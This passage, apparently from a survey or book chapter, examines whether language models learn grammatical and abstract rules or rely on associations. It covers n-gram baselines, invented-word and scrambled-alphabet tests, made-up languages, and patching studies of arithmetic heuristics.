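In a fuller study, *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), Reali and Christiansen's bigram model chose the correct question in 96 of 100 pairs. They concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to identify the right question, and that simple neural networks can exploit it. Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues investigated how the bigram model succeeded in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* (2008).

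They rebuilt the model with 9,643 utterances from the same recordings. It estimates the probability that the word w₂ follows the word w₁ as

P(w₂ | w₁) = ½ × c(w₁w₂)/c(w₁) + ½ × c(w₂)/N

where c is the number of occurrences in the recordings and N is the total number of words. The second term keeps the estimate above zero for pairs that never occurred. Multiplying the probabilities of all neighboring pairs gives the probability of the sentence. (Both teams reported cross-entropy, a logarithmic measure that ranks the two versions in the same way.)

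The questions "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" share the word pairs "is the", "the little", "little boy" and "boy who", so only the remaining three pairs in each matter when comparing them.

| Version | Pairs that differ | Product of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is, is crying, crying hurt | 0.135 × 0.00004 × 0.00003 |
| Ungrammatical | who crying, crying is, is hurt | 0.00004 × 0.007 × 0.00003 |

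"Who" occurred 47 times in the recordings, and "is" followed it 12 times. The probability of "is" after "who" is therefore half of 12/47, or 0.128, plus 0.007 for the overall frequency of "is", which gives 0.135. The other five pairs never occurred, so their probabilities depend only on how common the second word is. Even "is crying" was missing, because the mothers said "he's crying" and the model treats "he's" as a single word. "Crying" and "hurt" contribute the same factors to both products and cancel out. The remaining factors are 0.135 and 0.007, so the grammatical question comes out about 19 times as probable, even though the model doesn't represent clauses or subjects.

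In the repeat by Kam and colleagues, the model chose correctly in 87 of 100 sentence pairs, and 80 of these successes were due to the word pairs "who is" or "that is". Every grammatical test sentence contained one of these word pairs, because Reali and Christiansen had built all these sentences on the same pattern. In the recordings, "who is" occurred 12 times and "that is" 23 times, but always in sentences unrelated to the test questions, such as "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose." The recordings contained only 19 relative clauses introduced by "who", "that" or a similar word, and none of them included either word pair.

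Kam and colleagues then removed the accidental overlap between the relative pronouns "who" and "that" and other uses of the same words. In one experiment they marked the relative pronouns as separate words, and in another they replaced them with "the", whose equivalent also serves as a relative pronoun in languages such as German. They also tested other types of question in English and Dutch. The model could not choose between two versions of a question when both had the same probability.

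| Test sentences | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative "who" and "that" marked as separate words | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative "who" and "that" replaced by "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

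The question about the wagon shows how a tie arises. Its wrong version is "Is the wagon your sister pushing is red?", and none of the six word pairs that differ between the two versions occurred in the recordings. The estimates then depend only on the frequencies of "is", "pushing" and "red", which are the same for both versions. Breaking ties at random would have given the model about 60 percent on this type and between 39 and 49 percent on the others. The low percentages in the table are therefore partly due to ties, but even with random tie-breaking the model would have done no better than chance on four of the five types.

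Kam and colleagues allowed that a more powerful statistical model or a richer collection of speech might succeed, although larger collections had brought only modest gains in Kam's earlier work. They also considered whether confusing the two uses of "who" might help a child get started. But a child who similarly confused "this" and "that" might accept "Hug the boy this is crying", and they knew of no evidence that children make such errors.

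The exchange matters for networks as well as children. A network that chose correctly in 96 percent of the original sentence pairs would have done only what a table of word pairs can do. The same score on the other sentence types would rule out this bigram model as an explanation. Researchers should therefore find out why a baseline succeeds, so that they can predict which new sentences will make it fail.

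### Classifiers that see half of the problem

Another way to build a baseline is to hide the information that the rule needs. In natural language inference, the right answer depends on how two sentences are related. A classifier given only the second sentence can't use any rule about that relation, however powerful the classifier is.

In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained such a classifier on the two standard datasets of the time. It correctly answered about 67 percent of the problems in SNLI and 53 percent of those in MNLI, the dataset also used to train BERT for HANS. With three possible answers, guessing would give about 33 percent. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in them. When they needed a contradiction, for example, they often used a negative word such as "nobody". The classifier and the networks of that period are obsolete, but a new dataset can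 have the same flaw.

The difference between the network's score and the baseline's does not measure the rule's contribution. Suppose a network that sees both sentences scores 87 percent and the classifier scores 67 percent. The network must then be right and the classifier wrong on at least 20 percent of all problems, and possibly on as many as 33 percent, if the network's errors all fall on problems that the classifier gets right. Solving those problems requires something beyond the clues in the second sentence, but this could be another association, such as the number of words the two sentences share. The network may also have compared the sentences, rather than used the clues, on problems that the classifier gets right.

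### Grammar from a child's worth of text

The baseline method is now part of a much broader test of the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) introduced the PoSH-Bench benchmark in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They trained small transformers, LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four, on the same text. The training sets ranged from 10 million words, a low estimate of what children hear by age five, to 100 million. About three quarters of the text in the smaller sets was transcribed speech.

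The benchmark has 4,500 pairs of sentences, and a model is right if it finds the grammatical one more probable. The pairs cover four phenomena:

- **Question formation:** "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" is grammatical, but "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" is not.
- **Islands**, phrases from which a question word cannot be moved: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
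- **Binding**, which determines what words like "herself" can refer to: "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" is grammatical, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

Yang and colleagues filtered the collections of up to 50 million words, removing sentences that directly show the right pattern for question formation or binding. The removed sentences made up less than 0.3 percent of the text. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and chance is 50 percent.

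| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10M words | LSTM, 10M | 5-gram, 10M | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 100M | 5-gram, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 57.5 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 74.7 | 58.3 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 43.4 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 65.3 | 77.4 | 92.1 | 82.1 | 73.6 |

Trained on 10 million words, the transformers scored significantly above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. A comparison with the 5-gram model supports this for some phenomena but not for others. On question formation, the 5-gram model beat the transformer at every size of the filtered text and again at 100 million words. When the direct examples were left in the smaller collections, the transformer led by at most 4 points.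 These scores are therefore weak evidence that the transformer learned the rule for questions. On "wanna" with 10 million words, the two models scored almost the same.

The transformer did much better on binding. With 100 million words it was right 73.1 percent of the time, while the 5-gram model stayed below chance. Most of the transformer's success came from sentences like the one about the boy and the girl, where it reached 91.1 percent. It scored only 55.1 percent on the other binding test, where a sentence such as "Anna said that Mary's brother likes himself" requires the model to recognize that "himself" refers to the brother and not to Mary. The 5-gram model scored almost exactly 50 percent on this test at every size, as we would expect of a model that always prefers the same pronoun, because the test balances the two genders.

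A baseline below chance is especially useful because its associations favor the wrong answer. The clearest case is a type of island in which "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is grammatical and "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not. With 10 million words, the 5-gram model was right only 25.6 percent of the time, probably because the wrong version ends in the familiar sequence "like the girl". The transformer was also below chance at 10, 30 and 50 million words, scoring between 37.4 and 43.7 percent. With 100 million words, it reached 65.4 percent, while the 5-gram model scored 36.2 percent. GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 94.8 percent. This type of island therefore works like an opposite-answer test, and only the networks trained on more text passed it. The average for all islands doesn't show this because the transformers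 did well on the other two types from the start.

A single baseline comparison can also mislead. When Yang and colleagues trained the 5-gram model on 50 million words of filtered text, it scored 74.6 percent on "wanna". When they trained it on a version of the same size with the direct examples restored, it scored 5.8 percent, although the two texts differed very little. The transformer scored 84.9 and 75.2 percent on these texts, so its advantage was about 10 points on the first and 69 on the second.

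Current models do well on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on all nine types of sentence, though Yang and colleagues asked it directly which sentence was grammatical instead of comparing probabilities. The small networks are better evidence of what a learner can get from limited text. Even after training on 100 million words, the transformers scored well below the roughly 90 percent on binding that children reach by about age six, though the children were tested in a different kind of experiment.

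In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) doubt that such studies reveal much about children. Networks usually go through their training text several times, while a child hears each sentence once, and researchers disagree about what a realistic collection should contain. People can also judge a sentence without seeing a second version beside it. These are good reasons to be cautious about comparing networks with children, but they matter less for comparing the transformer with the 5-gram model, since both were trained on the same text and given the same test.

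### Predicting a network's predictions

A baseline can also be compared with a network word by word, without any grammar test. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 saved versions of language models from different stages of training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two other designs. Michaelov and colleagues recorded the probability that each version gave to words in ordinary sentences from the web, none of which were in its training data. They then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple measures:

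log P(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁ log P₁ + b₂ log P₅ + b₃S

P₁ is the word's frequency, P₅ is its 5-gram probability, and S measures how closely its embedding resembles the average embedding of the words in its context. Linear regression finds the weights b₀ to b₃ that fit best. The result is the share of the variance in the model's log-probabilities that the three measures explain, where 100 percent would mean perfect prediction.

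The share of variance that the three measures explained peaked at between 86 and 98 percent, depending on the model. The peak came early in training, when the models relied mostly on word frequency. In the next phase, the weight of frequency fell and the weight of the 5-gram probability rose. In the last phase, the weights began to settle. All three designs went through the same phases. The share of explained variance fell after the peak, most of all in the largest models, but after the very earliest steps it was always at least half.

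These figures measure how much of a network's behavior resembles simple statistics, but not how much of it comes from associations. A speaker with perfect grammar would also use common words often and familiar sequences more often than strange ones. Rules may also affect too few words to change the total variance much. Suppose the log-probabilities have a variance of 9, and a rule of agreement changes the log-probability of one word in 50 by 2. The rule contributes about 0.02 × 2² = 0.08, less than 1 percent of the variance. The three measures could then explain 98 percent of the variance in the predictions of a network that never makes an agreement error.

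The unexplained part is just as hard to interpret. The decline in the largest models came when they were already outperforming smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models had begun to use more complex cues. Such cues could include abstract rules, but they could also include further associations, such as sequences longer than five words or kinds of resemblance that the fixed embeddings miss.

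An experiment with an artificial language gives a more direct sign that transformers do more than count sequences. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, divided the language's words into categories and subcategories. Any word in category P came directly before a word in category Q, but each subcategory of P was followed by only one subcategory of Q. A bigram model without smoothing would give no probability to the other combinations, since they never occur. The transformer first learned only that Q words follow P words. It distinguished the two larger subcategories after about 69,000 training steps and the smallest ones after about 134,000.

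This order seems to conflict with the phases in natural text, where the models moved from single words to longer sequences. The two findings are compatible if both kinds of network began with coarse predictions and refined them later. The early overgeneralization is evidence against the network relying on a table of word pairs, because it was treating different words as members of one category. The network could still have been making associations based on resemblance, since words of the same category had acquired similar embeddings.

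### Are language models just larger n-gram models?

Critics of language models sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from n-gram models than a baseline allows. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to what they call the "String Statistics Strawman". According to this argument, grammar depends on structure, while language models, like early n-gram models, learn from the statistics of word strings. Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics cannot capture grammar, so, the argument goes, language models cannot capture it either.

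The last step does not follow, because a system that learns from strings may represent more than strings. Children learn from sound, but we don't conclude that they can represent only sounds. Working with probabilities doesn't rule out structure either, since a probabilistic grammar can build a sentence from nested phrases and still assign a probability to every string of words. Futrell and Mahowald compare judging current models by the failures of early n-gram models to using the Wright brothers' first flights to argue that jets can't cross the Atlantic.

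They accept that earlier networks often relied on the wrong heuristic, and again use English question formation as their example. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order instead of structure. Ahuja and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models could learn the structural rule from the same dataset when the training task was more realistic. The earlier failure therefore did not show that the data were insufficient, or that neural networks in general could not learn the rule.

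This reply is convincing against anyone who infers what a language model cannot do from what an n-gram model cannot do. It does not undermine the use of n-gram models as baselines, which doesn't require the two to work alike. When a 5-gram model beats a transformer on question formation, the test score is poor evidence for a rule, whatever the transformer is doing inside. Futrell and Mahowald rely less on test scores than on experiments that change a model's internal representations and observe the effect on its output. They also concede that these representations can be wrong about a sentence's structure and do not always generalize as people do.

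## Invented words, altered alphabets and made-up languages

An n-gram model has no counts for a word that never occurred in its training text, so invented words seem like an easy way to rule out memory. Jean Berko used them with children in 1958. A child learned that a creature was a "wug", saw two of them and had to complete "There are two ...". A child who said "wugs" couldn't be remembering the plural, because nobody had ever used it. The same test with "slug" wouldn't rule out memory, since the child might have heard "slugs".

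*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) argues that many tests of pretrained language models have the same flaw as the slug test. The test words are missing from the fine-tuning data but appear many times in the pretraining data. The same was true of the "new" letters in the zero-shot vocabulary test on T5.

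### Hedgehogs and bahufowus

Kim and colleagues examined COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Certain words appear in only one grammatical role in the training data. "Hedgehog", for example, occurs once, as part of a subject, and the network must later translate sentences such as "The cat saw the hedgehog", where it is part of the object. This is a fair test for a network that starts from random weights, but T5 had already processed a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly included sentences with "hedgehog" in the object.

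Kim and colleagues replaced the controlled words in two ways. In some experiments they used strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text. T5 splits these strings into familiar pieces, each with its own embedding. In other experiments they gave each word a single new token with a new embedding. They fine-tuned T5 until it translated every training example of these words perfectly, then tested the words in the position they had in training and in new ones.

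| Controlled words | Old position | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97% | 96% |
| Unseen strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 79% | 37% |
| New embeddings, starting near the average of all others | 38% | 7% |

The full test also includes new sentence structures, which lower the scores. T5 scored 83 percent on it with real words, 64 to 69 percent with unseen strings, and 32 or 6 percent with new embeddings. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated T5's ability to generalize.

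With unseen strings, T5 did about as well in new positions as in the old one, so its difficulty was with the unfamiliar word itself, not with moving it. But with new embeddings, moving the word was a serious problem. T5 could still produce the new tokens, since about 97 percent of its answers contained at least one, but it put them into wrong formulas.

Pretraining made this problem worse. A small version of T5 with new embeddings scored 75 percent on the full test without pretraining and 28 percent after full pretraining. The decline was not steady, since a version pretrained on 100 million tokens scored 79 percent. But the gap between old and new positions was 3 points without pretraining and 48 points after full pretraining.

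A system that manipulates symbols should not be affected by how a word is encoded once it has learned the word, but T5 clearly was. Unseen strings are a fairer comparison with people than words with untrained embeddings, though, because someone who hears "wug" recognizes its sounds. Kim and colleagues know of no human equivalent of a word with an untrained embedding.

### How a new word can behave like its neighbors

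A network can treat a new word as a noun without storing the category "noun". To fill a blank, a language model computes a vector for it from the rest of the sentence. Each word's score is the inner product of this vector and the word's embedding, and higher-scoring words get higher probabilities. Suppose the blank in "they can find the ..." has the vector [3, 1] and the blank in "it is quite ... of you" has [1, 3].

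| Word | Embedding | Score in "they can find the ..." | Score in "it is quite ... of you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | [1.0, 0.2] | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| kind | [0.2, 1.0] | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| wug | [0.7, 0.3] | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| dax | [0.3, 0.7] | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The ratio of two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so "wug" is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as probable as "dax" in the first sentence. In the second sentence, "dax" is more probable than "wug" by the same factor.

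The new words could have reached these positions in a single step. Let both start at [0.1, 0.1], and let the network train on "I saw a wug run". Known nouns fit this blank as well as the one after "they can find the", so pretraining has given both blanks similar vectors, say [3, 1]. To make "wug" more probable, the learning algorithm adds a fraction of the blank's vector to the word's embedding:

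[0.1, 0.1] + 0.2 × [3, 1] = [0.7, 0.3]

Training on "that book was very dax" moves the embedding of "dax" toward those of adjectives in the same way. The model can then use both words correctly in sentences they have never appeared in, because their embeddings are close to those of words that have appeared there.

The sentences come from *Abstraction via exemplars?*, in which Misra and Kim (2023) investigated whether BERT learns new words like this. They trained only the new words' embeddings, on one sentence each, and froze the rest of the network. The embeddings moved toward those of known words of the same category. Misra and Kim then skipped the training and gave new tokens embeddings picked at random from the region of a known category. BERT still chose the right one of two new words 70 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the categories, compared with 50 percent by chance.

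This is stronger evidence than the movement alone, because the researchers chose the positions before they saw BERT's answers. A position near known nouns was enough for BERT to treat a word as a noun. Misra and Kim conclude that a compressed record of examples can produce behavior that looks like abstraction.

Similar embeddings may also explain success on SCAN, a test in which networks translate commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. The training data contains "jump" only on its own, and the network must then translate commands like "jump twice". *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) reports scores of 95.0 percent for T5, a pretrained model, and 0.1 percent for a transformer without pretraining. But knowing the English word "jump" can't fully explain T5's success, because BART, which was also pretrained, scored only 0.4 percent.

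A transformer can learn the task without pretraining if its training data contains more verbs. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" that behaved like "walk", without making the training set larger. "Jump" still occurred only on its own. As the number of verbs grew, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, and accuracy became nearly perfect.

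Patel and colleagues also trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN data. The network generalized almost perfectly when fine-tuning could change only the embeddings and the output layer, but very poorly when it could change every weight. This may explain why T5 did so badly with new embeddings. If the rest of the network is frozen, it can learn a new word only by moving the word's embedding to a region that the network already processes correctly. If every weight can change, the network can fit the word's few training examples in some other way and leave its embedding far from those of similar words.

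Resemblance explains why a network treats "jump" like "walk", but not how it computes "walk twice". A system with an abstract rule for verbs would also need to recognize new verbs, and it could use their embeddings to do so. Success with a new word is therefore compatible with both a rule that applies to everything in a region of embedding space and separate learned responses for each kind of sentence.

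### A verb unlike any other

In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) tried to separate these possibilities. They taught BERT and two related models the nouns "thax" and "gorx" from 12 short sentences such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door" and "I sprayed the paint onto the gorx". The models then had to place the nouns in 78 kinds of sentence, including "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?" The models chose the right noun 81 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

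The embeddings again suggest how the models did it. "Thax" moved toward words for substances and "gorx" toward words for countable things. The models had already learned where such words go in each kind of sentence, so they did not need to learn how the sentences were related.

Wilson and colleagues then invented a verb, "blorked", that had no suitable neighbors. Its subjects came from one arbitrary set of six nouns and its objects from another, all chosen because the models had no clear preference for them as subjects or objects. They compare this to a video game in which players can blork only mushrooms, clocks and starfish. Someone who has heard only "I just blorked the mushroom" will presumably find "The mushroom was just blorked" natural. They did not test this thought experiment on people.

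When only the embedding of "blorked" could change, the models failed to learn even the training sentences, so Wilson and colleagues let all the weights change, with a penalty for altering the models' other predictions. BERT then put nouns in the right place 76 percent of the time in active sentences with the usual word order, but only 56 percent in ordinary passives. The seven other networks scored between 21 and 44 percent on passives. Scores below 50 percent suggest that they treated whatever came before the verb as its subject.

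Some English verbs cannot be made passive ("five dollars are cost by five tickets" is ungrammatical), and the models may have treated "blorked" as one of them. That could explain their results on passives, but not on questions like "Which clock has the player blorked?", which any verb allows. Across active sentences with the object first, the eight networks scored between 49 and 65 percent.

These experiments show how models can succeed through resemblance and where this fails, but they used BERT, T5 and related models from 2018 to 2020. With later models, researchers usually describe the unfamiliar material in the prompt, without further training.

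### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised such puzzles to study analogy. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave them to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem, and the psychologists concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

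The alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in any training text, so GPT-3 might have been relying on associations between letters. To test this, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rearranged 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a series of symbols. Each prompt gave the new order. In an alphabet that begins "a u c d e", for example, "a u c d" becomes "a u c e". A solver using the abstract rule "replace the last item with its successor" should do about as well as with the ordinary alphabet.

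On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, including the normal one, people scored 75 percent, GPT-3 49, GPT-4 45 and GPT-3.5 35. The gap between people and models was smaller on harder problems. When a problem also combined three complications, such as reversed order and distracting letters, people scored 26 percent and GPT-4 scored 20.

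In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism. They argue that solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet requires both seeing the analogy and working out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly, so a failure might come from the counting alone.

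They tested this with an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t". In one problem, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver must change "k w b f" in the same way. GPT-4, now able to write and run code, looked up the positions of the letters. The positions in the first string changed from 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17, so the last letter moved two places. The letter two places after *f* is *t*, which gives the correct answer, "k w b t".

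GPT-4 did significantly worse than people without using code, but about as well when it used code. Among the people, 99 solved problems with steps of one letter and 97 solved problems with steps of two. With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It did almost as well in a new scrambled alphabet, so it had probably not memorized the problems.

Some of GPT-4's errors also fitted a rule other than the intended one. If "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. Such alternative rules accounted for 46 percent of GPT-4's errors and 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

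The reply shows that GPT-4's failures did not prove that it lacked the abstraction, but is less convincing in arguing that counting caused them. The prompt in the version without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code also let it reason in writing, which might have helped even without code. Some more specific evidence supports the counting explanation. On ten problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 solved the only one in which it used code to measure the step and got the other nine wrong.

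Code also weakens the test and favors an associative explanation, because it turns the scrambled alphabet into numbers, which are at least as familiar as the normal alphabet. GPT-4 may then have continued a familiar number pattern, although nobody had suggested the conversion to it.

Two of Lewis and Mitchell's results are also hard to explain by counting. The models they tested could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, which is all that many of the simpler problems require. They also used grids of digits with one empty cell, usually in the bottom right corner. When they moved the empty cell elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 percent. GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell every time. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to its accuracy, so in this test it handled new items much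 better than a new layout.

The best current models no longer fail on the scrambled alphabet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of these models on 600 problems for each step size.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
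| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models did better with steps of two than the people in Webb and colleagues' experiment, who averaged 51.5 percent. Not all language models are therefore limited to the familiar alphabet. The scores do not show how the models succeed, and they vary greatly by type of problem. With steps of two, for example, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3 percent of sequences that contained a wrong letter.

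Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, taken from a set of problems that had been public for more than two years. It may have been in the new models' training data, in which case they could solve the problems from memory rather than by applying a rule. Testing them on a newly scrambled alphabet would be an easy way to settle this.

### Rules for languages that do not exist

A made-up language can go further than a scrambled alphabet, because its rules can require text that would be very improbable in any real language. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used such languages to test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial statistics, such as which tokens tend to occur together. They described the rules in English and gave no examples of correct output. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version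 of Llama 3 without instruction training, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Each model answered each task 50 times.

One set of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. Models sometimes repeat whatever is in the prompt, so Zimmerman and colleagues compared three requests: an ordinary story, an ordinary story with the rare pairs listed in the prompt, and a story in a new language built from those pairs. For the three models whose answers they had stripped of surrounding English, the typical share of rare pairs was zero in the ordinary story, 0.2 to 2.1 percent when the prompt listed the pairs, and 57 to 71 percent in the new language. Repetition had a measurable effect, but a far smaller one than the instruction to use the pairs. Llama, by contrast, used hardly any rare pairs even when told to.

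In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. A second version also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning and to feel random. Verbs that occur close together in English are usually related, so this requirement goes against ordinary word statistics. In every model, the embeddings of the paired verbs were less similar in the second version. The models had evidently responded to the request, though the word "random" might simply have made unusual verbs more likely.

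The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In the first, *-qw* marks the past, *-jx* the present and *-kz* the future. In the second, *-jx* marks the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future. A model that copies *-qw* from a past-tense sentence in the first language therefore moves the event into the future, so the familiar response is wrong, as it was in the vocabulary flip. The models had to combine about 15 such rules.

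All five models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, but a model could do this just by copying whole endings from the prompt. A second translation task removed this shortcut, since the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt and consisted mainly of digits and punctuation marks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, median similarity was 0.65 for Qwen3 with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 with reasoning also produced some translations that matched an answer key exactly.

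Memory is an unlikely explanation for these matches. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also used n-gram statistics from the collections as a baseline. Its most probable next token was part of the correct answer for only one of 12 versions of the translation prompts.

The study provides strong evidence against the claim it tested, but that claim is narrower than an associative explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that the models' abstractions may come from statistical learning, and they did not look inside the models. The rare letter pairs could reflect a learned association between requests for an invented language and the use of whatever units the prompt lists. Parts of the translations could also rely on existing associations, such as the one between "two"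 and "2".

A whole correct translation is harder to explain by association. The model must look up what the prompt assigns to each symbol and substitute it, and if it does this for any symbol, the operation is abstract in the relevant sense. But the models did much worse when the symbols were less familiar, which we would not expect from an abstract rule alone. Tokenization may explain part of the decline, because unusual strings break into more tokens and each additional token is another chance to make a mistake.

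## Looking inside for heuristics

Researchers cannot tell from test scores alone how a network finds its answers, so they also alter one part of the network, let the rest run as usual and see whether the answer changes. The main method, patching, replaces the values in that part with the values it had on another input. This addresses Marcus's old complaint that a network may never use the information a researcher finds in a hidden layer. Such interventions show whether a part affects the output, but researchers disagree about how much more they prove.

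### Patching step by step

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used patching to study arithmetic in four language models that are now old: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, without written steps or code. Each operand and each result was a single token, so a model had to produce "158" in one step rather than work it out digit by digit.

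In each layer of a transformer, a small fully connected network follows the attention heads and processes each position separately. Its hidden units are usually called neurons. The heads and this network add their outputs to a running vector, which the next layer reads. Patching takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the output of every part.
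2. Run the model on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one part with the stored output.
3. Let the later layers continue from the replaced values.
4. Compare the probabilities of 158 and 38 with those from an undisturbed run.

If P is a probability before patching and P\* is the probability after it, the effect of the part is

E = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

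Suppose patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The first term is 2 and the second is 1, so E is 1.5. A part that plays no role has an effect of 0.

In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads had a large effect. Three of them copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. From layer 16 of 32 onward, a simple classifier could read the answer from the vector at that position. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the fully connected parts of the later layers produce the answer.

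They then tested whether the important parts, which they call a circuit, were sufficient. They replaced the output of every other part with its average over all arithmetic prompts, which removes information about the particular problem. Let N be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. Then

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(whole model) − N(nothing))

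where N(nothing) is the value when averages replace every part. Faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

The 96 percent measures how much of the support for the correct answer the circuit preserves, not how many problems the circuit solves alone. For example, if the correct answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, N is 0.95. If N(nothing) is 0.2, faithfulness is 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94, even though the model gives the wrong answer.

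### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues next patched individual neurons. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. That is about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers.

A neuron's output is a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activity, and this vector can raise the scores of certain tokens. To understand a neuron, a researcher therefore needs to know which problems activate it and which answers it promotes. One neuron in Llama 3 8B was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a remainder, to a pattern of digits (such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place) or to two equal operands. Nikankin and colleagues call each such pattern a heuristic.

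They classified the neurons automatically. For a heuristic that covered 1,000 problems, for example, they took the 1,000 problems on which a neuron had its strongest effect, and counted the neuron as implementing the heuristic if the two sets overlapped by at least 60 percent. By this standard, 91 percent of the top neurons implemented at least one heuristic. They had drawn up the list of heuristics after inspecting the neurons, so this figure shows that the description fits but does not confirm a prediction.

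The next table shows how three heuristics could together produce the answer to "226 − 68 =". The first is the range heuristic just described. The other two are invented, but they are of kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found. For simplicity, each heuristic adds one point.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
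| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

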